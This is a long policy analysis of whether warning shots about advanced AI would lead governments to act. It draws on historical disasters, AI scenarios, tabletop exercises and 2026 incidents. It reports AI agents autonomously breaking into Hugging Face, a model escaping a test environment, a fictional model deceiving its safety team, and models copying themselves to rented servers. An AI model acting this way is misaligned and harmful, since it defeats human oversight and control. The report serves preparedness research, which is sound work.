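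The cause of the ozone hole was also uncertain during most of the negotiations. Some of the strongest evidence against CFCs came from research flights over Antarctica in August and September 1987, as the talks were ending. The older theory that CFCs deplete ozone was therefore a large part of why governments agreed to binding cuts, though the hole added urgency.

Commercial interests had changed too. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits. It expected to be able to make substitutes, and a worldwide rule would stop competitors from undercutting it with the older, cheaper chemicals. The protocol's design also helped, because it started with partial cuts and let governments tighten them as the science and the substitutes improved. In 1990 governments agreed on a full phase-out.

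### COVID-19

COVID-19 did far more harm than any of these events but had little effect on prevention. Several warnings had preceded it. After the 2003 SARS outbreak, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) strengthened their reporting duties in 2005. The 2014 Ebola epidemic then exposed continuing weaknesses in the international response.

DeLeo and colleagues, who include Birkland, examined whether COVID-19 was a focusing event. They counted mentions of infectious diseases in the *New York Times* and the record of US congressional debates from 1995 to 2020, and compared the counts with case numbers. Only SARS and COVID-19 had a statistically significant effect on mentions in both sources. COVID-19 dominated the agenda, but it fitted Birkland's definition badly because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place, and experts had expected a pandemic. By early 2021 Congress had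 spent heavily on relief but had not changed institutions to prevent another pandemic.

The study's explanation is that a long crisis takes up the attention reform would need. Legislators have to keep hospitals and businesses going, and by the time they can look ahead, the public may have moved on. But the study covers only the first year of the pandemic, and it predicted larger reforms once the crisis receded.

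WHO members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement and adopted it in May 2025, more than five years after the organisation declared an emergency. The United States did not take part. The agreement gives the WHO no power to enforce it, and governments postponed the details of a central part on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them.

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, So8res (2022) is pessimistic about what governments would do after a warning about AI. Readers debated the essay largely by citing the COVID-19 pandemic. Daniel Kokotajlo objected in a comment that COVID-19 is only one example, and that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. His objection is fair, and it is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the example of Chernobyl.

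### Action before a disaster

Biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA before it had hurt anyone. In the early 1970s they learned to combine genes from different species, and some worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after Berg's letter.

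Several things made this possible. Only a few laboratories could do the work, and many of the American ones depended on NIH money, so a condition on grants was enough to bind them. The pause was short and covered only some experiments. Scientists already knew how to contain dangerous microbes, and they could also use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Scientists also had a strong reason to act, because they feared that politicians would otherwise write stricter rules. There was hardly any biotechnology industry to object.

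The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, an international example, forbids countries to put nuclear weapons in orbit or station them on the Moon. No such weapon had caused a disaster, but there had been a warning of a kind in July 1962, when the United States exploded a nuclear bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific and the radiation damaged several satellites, including Britain's first. In 1963 the UN General Assembly called on countries not to place nuclear weapons in orbit, and the treaty made that request legally binding just over three years later.

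Neither superpower gave up much by agreeing not to put bombs in orbit. Both already had missiles that could reach the other's cities faster and more accurately than an orbiting bomb could, and each wanted to be sure that the other would not try to deploy one. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which had banned military bases on a largely unused continent, gave them a model.

A slow warning can also lead to preparation. The H5N1 strain of bird flu infected small numbers of people over several years without causing a pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues describe how American policymakers used the time to revise emergency organisation and vaccine liability rules. These measures were more for coping with a pandemic than for preventing one, but a theory that considered only sudden shocks would not account for them.

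### Five proposed conditions

Writers on AI governance have used such cases to identify five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a warning: a capable institution already exists, the cause of the event is clear, the harm crosses borders, countries' political interests are aligned, and a solution is ready. The table shows how these conditions apply to all seven main cases, including those in which no disaster had occurred.

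| Case | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Aligned politics | Ready solution | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | Untested | Yes, for one country | No treaty |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions in five months |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Slight | Only for a voluntary plan | Yes | Non-binding plan in six months |
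| Ozone hole | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, by 1987 | Partly | Binding limits in 28 months |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Weak | Partly | Agreement after more than five years |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, nationally | No harm yet | No | Yes, among scientists | Yes | National guidelines |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Yes | No disaster yet | Slight | Yes | Yes | Binding treaty |

Chernobyl meets all five conditions and was followed by the fastest treaty, but the other cases match the conditions less closely. Cross-border harm was not necessary for the Outer Space Treaty, and it was not enough to produce a strong pandemic agreement. The ozone negotiators reached an agreement before the cause of the ozone hole was certain.

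A suitable body existed in every one of these cases, so they cannot show whether one is necessary. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines suggests that countries can agree on rules without one. The UN's disarmament conference was deadlocked, so a group of governments led by Canada set up separate talks and had a treaty ready to sign in 14 months. But the United States, Russia and China did not join, and their absence would seriously weaken a treaty on frontier AI.

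Aligned political interests fit the results best, partly because people tend to infer them from the results. If governments sign a treaty, for example, an observer concludes that their interests must have been aligned. Alignment is a useful condition only if someone can find evidence of it beforehand, such as DuPont's change of position a year before the Montreal Protocol.

The list also leaves out how much governments want the thing they are asked to give up. In another comment on So8res's essay, Kaj Sotala recalls research in which Anders Sandberg concluded that things are "easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". Orbiting bombs and replaceable CFCs fit this description. Nuclear weapons are the main counterexample, because they have spread slowly even though many countries could have benefited from them. But both superpowers wanted to stop the spread and could pressure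 their allies. A similar effort on AI would need the United States and China to want the same limits and to accept those limits themselves.

### How the choice of cases affects the lesson

Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, which could combine in 32 ways even if each were simply present or absent. The cases are also connected. Three Mile Island led to guidelines that helped negotiators after Chernobyl, and the American nuclear industry's inspection body became a model for an international association of operators in 1989.

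A bigger problem is that people remember events that changed something. AI Impacts collected events that activists had used to demand new policies, which leaves out most of the warnings that everyone ignored. Suppose there had been 100 serious warnings, of which ten led to an international agreement, and that a capable institution existed in nine of those ten cases and in 72 of the 90 that led to nothing. Agreement would have followed 9 of the 81 warnings with an institution, or 11 per cent, and 1 of the 19 without one, or 5 per cent. The institution would be associated with about twice the chance of agreement, but most warnings would still have led to nothing even where one existed. Someone who studied only the successes would find an institution in 90 per cent of them and might think it decisive.

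New rules are also not always a success, because an event can strengthen rules on the wrong subject. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease among the events behind Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops, although the disease spread through animal feed and had little to do with genetic modification. A frightening AI incident could similarly lead to strict rules for the product in the news but none for more dangerous internal models.

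### Which conditions AI meets today

The break-in at Hugging Face fits most of Birkland's definition. It was sudden and unusual, it revealed possible future harm, and politicians and the public learned on the same day who was responsible. Several other 2026 incidents fit less well because companies disclosed them months later, one at a time. Kingdon's theory also fits the early response in Washington, where the FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft published before the break-in.

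AI only partly meets the five conditions for an international agreement. In 1986, the IAEA had technical expertise, the trust of rival powers and experience in drafting treaties. No institution for AI has all three. Several governments formed a network of AI safety institutes in 2024, but China was not a founding member. In 2025, the United Nations created a scientific panel on AI that can assess evidence but cannot negotiate rules.

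The cause of some AI incidents has been clear, but usually because a company searched its own logs. Radiation from Chernobyl set off alarms in Sweden, so other countries could detect the accident even if the Soviet government didn't admit it. If an AI agent entered a country's systems, that country might find signs of an intruder but be unable to tell whose model it was or whether a person had directed it.

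Some AI incidents have crossed borders, including OpenAI's use of a German wiki and its agent's entry into an Australian government portal. But the known harm was slight, so other governments have had less reason to demand a treaty than Europeans had after Chernobyl in 1986. The incidents resemble Three Mile Island, which caused alarm but little injury. That accident led to strong domestic reform because the United States already had a nuclear regulator, whereas it has no equivalent for frontier AI.

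Political alignment is the weakest of the five. President Trump has accepted the idea of guardrails only if they do not leave the United States far behind China. AI is far more valuable to governments and companies than CFCs or bombs in orbit were. Some company leaders support binding rules, as DuPont did in 1986, but DuPont expected to sell a substitute for CFCs, and AI companies have no comparable substitute for more capable models.

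Governments could adapt the EU's reporting deadlines into an agreement to warn one another about dangerous AI incidents, much as they did for nuclear accidents. A limit on training would require them to check whether another country is secretly training a more powerful model, and they have no tested way to do that. If a serious AI accident crossed borders soon, an early notification treaty would therefore be a realistic goal, especially if someone had already drafted it. Limits on the models themselves would probably take years longer, as reactor safety rules did after Chernobyl.

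## What do scenarios and exercises show about how governments would respond?

No government has yet handled a catastrophic AI accident, so researchers use three methods to study how governments might respond. A written scenario describes a chain of future events. It can show how one decision limits the next, but the author decides what every official does. In an exercise, people play the decision-makers, which can reveal disagreements and gaps that an author would miss, though the players have only a few hours and nothing at stake. In capability-based planning, researchers work out what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises. This can identify missing powers and skills, but it cannot predict whether officials would use them in time.

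### Scenarios of fast and slow progress

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and Lifland first published in April 2025, describes a fictional American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. In autumn 2027, the company's safety team finds signs that its newest model is deceiving it. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese project is only months behind. The public learns of the problem when someone leaks it to a newspaper. A small committee of company leaders and officials must then decide whether to keep using the model. The story has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using the model and AI eventually kills most people. In the other, the committee slows down and humans keep control.

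The warning in this story is detected, understood and passed to people with authority, so the outcome depends on what they decide. The scenario suggests that ambiguous evidence and a close rival could lead even a well-informed committee to carry on. It does not predict what a government would do, because the same evidence leads to both endings.

The scenario roughly follows the course of events its authors considered most likely. Their median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task, ran from 2028 to 2035. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts real progress at 58 to 66 per cent of the scenario's pace, or 75 per cent when averaged over individual predictions. At 65 per cent, a step the scenario places 12 months away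 would take about 18 months, which gives governments somewhat longer to prepare.

The *AI 2027* authors graded their own predictions. The *AI 2027 Tracker* is run independently, but its maintainer partly calibrates it against those grades, so it is not a fully independent check. Better evidence comes from forecasters who had disagreed with the scenario. FutureSearch had expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, one of its forecasters wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

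As in the story, AI companies in 2026 usually had the evidence of misbehaviour before governments did. But the first big public alarm came from an attack on another company, 15 months earlier than the fictional leak, and no joint committee of officials and company leaders was in place to decide what to do.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has published a contrasting scenario in which businesses take years to fit AI into complex work. Investors see the first signs of trouble when AI fails to transform the economy as promised, and funding for huge new training facilities dries up. Governments in this scenario would have more time to respond and less reason to hurry. The assumption about funding has not held. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that AI investment this year is on track to exceed the output of a top-30 national economy. The assumption about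 slow integration has held up better, as they also find that doubts about the reliability of AI agents are holding back adoption.

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight scenarios. In one of them, "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development, according to a summary by geopolitic.ro (2025). This is a reactive response to a warning that everyone can see. The scenario assumes that rival countries would draw the same lesson from the malfunction and trust each other to stop, which governments did not do after the much smaller incidents of 2026.

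### What players did in the exercises

The longest published record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Most had 8 to 12 players, divided into teams representing the United States, China and two technology companies.

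Each turn covers two years. Every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among new technologies, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep some of their choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. New technologies create "concerns", such as unemployment or disinformation, that players can try to reduce.

Governments in these games mostly acted after problems appeared. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were trying to automate jobs on a large scale. Global stability, which started at 7 out of 10, typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. When governments did take strong safety measures early, they sometimes shifted their attention to other issues in later turns.

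In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to delay for safety reasons. No team did, although many players knew the risks well and had spent the game warning others about them. If 40 teams faced this choice independently, 40 refusals would suggest that fewer than about 7 per cent of such teams would delay. But the games were not independent, because the same three facilitators ran them and recruited players largely by word of mouth. Players sometimes paused development earlier in the game, which often led to better outcomes. Pausing may be easier when the most advanced AI is not yet close to deployment.

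The research organisation RAND runs shorter crisis games called "Day After" exercises. Its American AGI games last two hours and have 10 to 16 participants, who usually play senior national security officials advising the president. After discussing a crisis, they learn how it has developed and discuss it again. The table compares the published results of RAND's exercises with those of Intelligence Rising.

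| Exercise | Games | When players enter | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Before the most dangerous AI exists | Governments fall behind companies |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | After a cyberattack has killed 26 people | Nobody knows who attacked |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | After reports of a Chinese AGI programme | Officials cannot easily check technical claims |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | After an AI-generated virus has escaped | Surveillance and early warning are too weak |
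| European exercises | 3 | After criminals have begun using a state-backed model | Officials cannot agree when it becomes a national crisis |

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which the players' response to an attack depended heavily on who was behind it. They wanted to prepare for conflict around Taiwan if China was responsible, but wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks if the attack came from an AI system that nobody controlled. They could not do both, but they could agree on a few measures that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

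The players learned a week later that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The exercise anticipated a real delay, as OpenAI took nine days to connect the Hugging Face intrusion with its own agents. But the players received this information automatically, whereas a real government might have to wait for a company to find it.

Two Moonshots was the only one of the RAND exercises that asked players to respond to a sign of future danger before anyone had been harmed. They first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, then that an American company claimed to have reached it. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's, while those most worried about safety were willing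 to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Responding early to a warning sign can therefore increase a danger or reduce it.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players in the Viral Uplift exercises, which involved 119 participants, considered better biological surveillance and early warning the most urgent need. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet ministers. Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own assessment of its model. Acting against the developer was awkward because, in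 the exercise, their government had publicly backed and funded it.

### How the design shapes the result

A game's designers can build its conclusions into the rules. The designers of Intelligence Rising deliberately made companies race ahead unless governments acted proactively. They also gave each government only two policy actions every two years, while real governments can work on many policies at once. The finding that governments react too slowly therefore comes partly from the rules. The refusal to delay deployment is better evidence about the players, because the facilitators openly offered them that choice.

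The three facilitators had a great deal of influence because they helped design the game, ran it, interpreted players' actions and co-wrote the study. They completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. Most players came from Europe or North America and were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' finding that China behaved more consistently than the United States mainly shows how Western players imagine China.

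In most of RAND's exercises the harm has already begun when play begins, so the results cannot show whether players would have acted on an earlier sign. This was deliberate, because Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, given how uncertain AGI's effects are. In some RAND exercises players also ask what could have prevented the crisis, but by then they know what happened. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, draws on a day-long exercise with the Canadian government in spring 2025. It instead recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, partly because there might be little time.

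The choice of players also affects the results. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency groups. All 11 players in one group had government experience, compared with one of the 12 in another. A group of analysts may be good at spotting technical problems but know less about which agency would resist an order or how long a legal review takes.

A better test of early action would begin with a weak warning sign and make players give something up to respond. Researchers could make the danger real in some games and a false alarm in others, then measure how often players acted in each case. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations, so running enough games for this comparison would be practical.

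### Planning without a forecast

Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top of the list. Influenza headed the UK's list from 2008 to 2020, but the resulting plans did not anticipate a disease that spread widely through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) argues that this approach works especially badly for AI, because experts disagree widely about what will happen and when.

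The UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. If a government needed three years to build a defence, it would have to start at least a year before the danger could appear in the assessment.

Capability-based planning, which governments already use in defence and civil emergencies, starts from what a government must be able to do. Mengesha and colleagues apply it to AI in four steps:

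1. Planners collect a deliberately varied set of scenarios. For each type of threat, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm. This gives eight combinations, and they look for a scenario to fit each one.
2. They list capabilities as an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployed models".
3. They rate each capability in each scenario. They ask whether it would be relevant, whether a government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also score how much it would help and how much damage it would do.
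4. They choose a rule for setting priorities. One rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without causing severe harm, while another counts only those that would change the outcome.

Suppose that a designated lead agency would help somewhat in seven of eight scenarios, and that the ability to cut off a model's computing power would be decisive in three. The agency ranks first, seven to three, if every scenario in which a capability helps is counted, but the cut-off ranks first, three to zero, if only decisive help counts. Neither ranking requires estimating when a scenario would happen or how likely it is.

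The method still depends on planners' judgement about which scenarios to include. If they added five scenarios in which only the cut-off helped, the cut-off would lead by eight to seven even under the first rule. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of scenarios acts as a hidden set of weights. In the United States, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Choosing the features in advance makes this bias easier to see but does not remove it.

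The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each one. Under most rules for ranking the capabilities, the highest priorities were mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries. If a larger study confirmed this, governments could start on both before agreeing how likely a disaster was. The pilot also suggested that a government could not improvise most capabilities during a crisis. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of the 12, so a government that had prepared most of them could still fail.

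### How ready are governments?

The UK already has a process that could use this method. Its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment examined all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that it lacks a set of AI scenarios. Drawing on a 2025 review of the UK's resilience plan by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, they add that the national risk register treats AI as a chronic, slowly developing risk. This leaves the capabilities assessment as the only active route for preparing for a sudden AI crisis, and no department has clear responsibility for working out what such a crisis would require.

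The Athens Roundtable, an expert forum organised by The Future Society, found that much of the capacity to respond to AI incidents exists only in written plans. A plan may name an agency that has no technical staff, or rely on a contact at an AI company who left a year ago. An unannounced drill would quickly expose both problems. If-then commitments and reporting laws do not provide this capacity, because they assume that someone in government can check a company's claims and act on its reports.

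### From a first sign to a response

Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased frontier model copying itself to rented cloud servers. The first sign might be an unusual transfer of data out of the developer's network. The developer or the cloud company could detect it, but a government probably could not. Officials would therefore depend on a report, which some current laws might not require until the model had hurt someone.

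If the company does call the government, officials must first find out whether the model was stolen or moved itself, because a foreign state may be behind a theft. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted a team that could make this judgement quickly, and noted that most of the necessary experts work for AI companies. Officials would then need to know which agency was in charge and whether the event was serious enough for emergency measures. The European exercises suggest that deciding how serious it was could alone delay the response.

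They would then have to find the servers running the copies, reach the companies that own those servers and have the legal power to order a shutdown. In the UK, ministers can make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but they would have to show that the escaped model threatened serious damage, possibly before it had done anything harmful. The regulations would not apply to servers abroad, so the government would need help from other countries to shut those down. The American players wanted a channel to China ready before any such crisis.

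The most serious gap is this ability to contain the model. A government could appoint a lead agency and agree a threshold within weeks, at little cost. A targeted shutdown requires technical tools, tested arrangements with cloud companies, new legal powers and cooperation from other countries, which could take years to put in place. In the pilot, existential scenarios required only one group of capabilities that less severe ones did not, which was containing models and the computing they run on. Planners who wait for a moderate crisis to show what is missing might therefore never discover that they need these capabilities.

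## Will a clear warning about advanced AI come in time, and will it be heeded?

Waiting for a moderate crisis before preparing for a catastrophic one is reasonable only if the moderate crisis comes first, leaves enough time, and leads people to do the right thing. People who study AI risk disagree about all three.

### Will weaker systems fail first?

Optimists expect weaker AI systems to misbehave visibly before stronger ones can cause a catastrophe. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a post from August 2026, takes seriously the fear that AI would jump from harmless to powerful enough to cause human extinction, with no time to respond. It treats the incidents of 2026 as a reason for more hope, because they came before any catastrophe and both companies and officials paid attention. Even so, it gives people only a 30 per cent chance of identifying a misaligned AGI and stopping it from taking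 over.

*Preparing for a warning shot* gives a political reason for hope. Governments find it hard to justify rules against a danger that may never appear, but after an incident, advocates can ask them to "respond to demonstrated failures". Engineers also gain a real case to study.

Some optimists think leaders could act before any disaster happens. Politicians can often put off acting because most disasters don't threaten them personally, but an AI catastrophe could kill them too. The optimists point to nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments understood before anyone had set one off. After the Second World War, both superpowers said they wanted nuclear disarmament. But the disarmament talks failed, and the same understanding had earlier led governments to build the bomb. The United States began its project partly because it feared Germany would build one first.

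*Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the pessimistic case. It accompanies a book calling for a halt to work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). It argues that a superintelligence would have no reason to make a clumsy attempt that let people shut it down, so any visible failure would come from a much weaker system and look less alarming. People would call the failure a contrived test or role play, and would treat a slightly more competent attempt a few months later as old news. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* also predicts no useful warning from superintelligence, but says weaker systems will provide "a few extra chances".

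An AI system that tries to escape and fails has probably overestimated its chances, so the attempts people see tend to come from systems with poor judgement. If the failures stopped, developers might have solved the problem, or newer systems might be better at judging when an attempt would succeed.

The book's page, from August 2025, describes the response to warning signs up to then as a collective shrug. That is no longer accurate, since the Hugging Face attack led to investigations, bills, a lawsuit and pauses at OpenAI. But many people explained the attack away. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes readers who called it a marketing stunt, attributed it to training on science fiction, or said there was little to worry about because the agents had no real intentions, though none of these explanations would make another break-in less likely.

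If Anyone Builds It also doubts that AI companies could learn enough from a warning. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause, and six of the seven later missions meant to land on the Moon did so. AI companies more often retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. OpenAI did somewhat better in 2026, when it traced part of its agents' behaviour to rewards in training, though this falls well short of knowing how the model produces the behaviour.

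### Eight conditions for a warning that works

A group of researchers who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development have proposed eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to bring about effective action:

- **Likely:** the event is plausible, given what people know now.
- **Timely:** it happens while prevention is still possible.
- **Visceral:** it makes a strong impression on people.
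- **Sudden:** it happens fast enough to create a shared moment.
- **Unexpected:** it contradicts what the audience believed.
- **Attributed to AI:** people think AI caused it, whether or not it did.
- **Provoking backlash:** it turns people against further AI development.
- **Response available:** a workable policy is ready, with people in a position to promote it.

They then assessed several kinds of event. They left out the last condition, because it depends more on political preparation than on the event.

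| Event | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic caused with AI's help | Visceral, sudden and unexpected | Hard to trace to AI; people may want more AI to fight disease |
| AI in military command systems | Already happening | Gradual and partly secret; armed forces find it useful |
| Armed robots used against people | Visceral and increasingly plausible | Gradual; people may blame the police or the manufacturer |
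| Far better drones through AI-written software | Could alarm security officials | May look like normal progress and attract investment |
| Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Visceral, and often possible to trace to AI | People are used to cyberattacks; companies will offer AI as the defence |

A backlash is doubtful in every case. Ukraine, for example, presents its ground robots as a way to save soldiers' lives, so people who see them in action may want their own army to buy some.

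The researchers' comparison of past cyberattacks suggests that attacks make more of an impression when they disrupt daily life than when they are technically serious. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but people outside the security field soon forgot the attack. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, affected only billing systems, but the company stopped its pipeline as a precaution and drivers queued for petrol.

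The researchers conclude that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response, so governments should act now. Their backlash condition makes this conclusion more likely, because the condition reflects their aim of stopping AI development. A pandemic that led governments to build much better defences against disease would fail the condition, even if those defences saved millions of lives.

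Any list of eight requirements also makes success look unlikely. If an event had an 80 per cent chance of meeting each condition, and the conditions were independent, its chance of meeting all eight would be only 17 per cent. But there may be more than one warning. With five independent warnings, the chance that at least one met every condition would be about 60 per cent. The chance would be lower if each ignored warning made people less responsive to the next, as pessimists expect.

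### How the Hugging Face attack measures up

The researchers did not assess incidents in which an AI system acts on its own, but their conditions can be applied to the Hugging Face attack.

The attack meets the first condition because it happened. It was also timely in that it came before any known permanent loss of control. But *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* points out that people could pass the point of no return without noticing, so nobody knows how much time remains.

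Sam Altman called the attack the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", according to *Highlights From The Discourse*. It seems to have affected the public less than it did some insiders. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that confidence that AI will act in the public interest was 46 per cent in August 2026, about the same as in late 2024. Confidence fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans, so party politics probably influenced opinion more than the attack did. Many people were already worried. In an Economist/YouGov poll from May, reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), 71 per cent said AI development was moving too fast.

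The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Kahn and Forlini called the attack a warning shot in a headline. According to Platformer, attention surged again in late August, when the outside investigators published their 91-page report.

Attribution was unusually clear. Lawfare notes that Hugging Face blamed an autonomous AI system on July 16, and OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later. Investigators of a pandemic might never learn who or what caused it.

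The evidence on backlash is mixed. According to *AI #185*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September that AI companies would need to find ways to cooperate and slow down. Most politicians wanted rules rather than a halt. *AI #179 Part 2* quotes Senator Mark Warner, who sponsored one of the stricter bills, as saying that "America does need to win the AI race", though not with "no guardrails at all".

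Lawmakers had already drafted rules on audits and incident reports, but no mechanism for an international slowdown was ready. That is why AI company employees asked the US government in July to support work on one.

The remaining condition, that the event be unexpected, is the hardest to judge. The attack surprised many people, but *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, argues that little about it was new. In November 2025 the company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude, Anthropic's model, to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful operations. That winter, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had escaped from a test environment. On July 1 a security firm described what may be the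 first extortion attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish.

The essay suggests that the Hugging Face attack got more attention than these cases because it was a good story, close to science fiction, and because AI companies stressed that it mattered. By contrast, Anthropic had described the Mythos escape deep inside a 244-page document, and little-known security firms had published the details of the Mexican attack.

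But a company's emphasis can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic publicised the Chinese operation, which made front pages, and by the essay's own account the urgency had faded within a month. The cases also differ in who was to blame. Human criminals or spies directed the Chinese and Mexican operations, so people could see them as ordinary crime with a new tool. Researchers had told Mythos to try to escape. In the Hugging Face case, AI agents attacked a real company although nobody had asked them to, so it was much harder to blame anyone but the AI and its developer.

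### Why a worse disaster may not slow a race

Even a warning that everyone understands may not change what developers do. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy AGI. The model uses five quantities:

- *V* is the value of AGI if it is safe.
- *π* is the probability that it is safe.
- *D* is the cost of a disaster to each side if it is not.
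- *I* is what the leader spends on deployment.
- *S* is the share of *V* that goes to the follower.

The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Both sides suffer equally from a disaster, so the term (1 − *π*)*D* appears in both payoffs and cancels out when a player compares leading with following. The remaining difference is (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*.

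Suppose AGI is worth 100, has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and costs 10 to deploy, and the follower gets nothing.

| | If a disaster costs each side 100 | If a disaster costs each side 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's payoff | 80 − 20 − 10 = 50 | 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 |
| Follower's payoff | −20 | −200 |
| Advantage of leading | 70 | 70 |

In the right-hand column, the leader expects to lose 130 but deploys anyway, because it would lose 200 by following. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region". This region covers values of AGI from 12.5 to 37.5 with the smaller disaster, and from 12.5 to 262.5 with the larger one. If a warning shot convinced both sides that a disaster would be ten times worse than they had thought, they would still race, but would now expect to lose by racing.

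A warning can even speed up the race if each side believes it is the more careful one. Suppose a player estimates its own chance of deploying safely at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70. Its advantage from leading then rises from 80 with the smaller disaster to 170 with the larger one, because a worse disaster makes it more important to keep the less careful rival from deploying first.

These results assume that the rival will certainly deploy if the player does not. If neither side deploys, both get zero, which is much better than losing 130. Suppose a player thinks its rival will go ahead with probability *q*. With the larger disaster, a player that waits loses 200*q* on average, so waiting is better than leading whenever *q* is below 65 per cent. With the smaller disaster, leading yields 50 and waiting yields zero at best, so the player always leads. A worse disaster therefore does encourage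 restraint when there is a real chance that the rival will hold back.

Tan acknowledges that an earlier RAND model, in which the players choose before the race begins, allows stable cooperation when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the AGI race is already under way, so each side must take the other's acceleration as given. This is plausible for the United States and China, which know little about each other's intentions. It is less convincing for American companies, since OpenAI's August pause showed that one of them can hold back alone, at least briefly.

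The model also assumes that the winner takes everything. If the follower were guaranteed half the value, leading would bring no advantage, and each side would prefer the other to bear the burden of deployment. Tan therefore recommends agreements to share the benefits.

Tan's other remedy is to make only the leader liable, so that the harm from a disaster no longer cancels out. In the example, charging the leader a penalty above 350 if its system proved unsafe would make following the better choice. The penalty would have to be twice the disaster's harm to each side, or 2,000, to stop every deployment that would leave the two sides worse off overall. Tan accepts that nobody could pay such a sum after a global disaster, and that nobody could collect it after human extinction.

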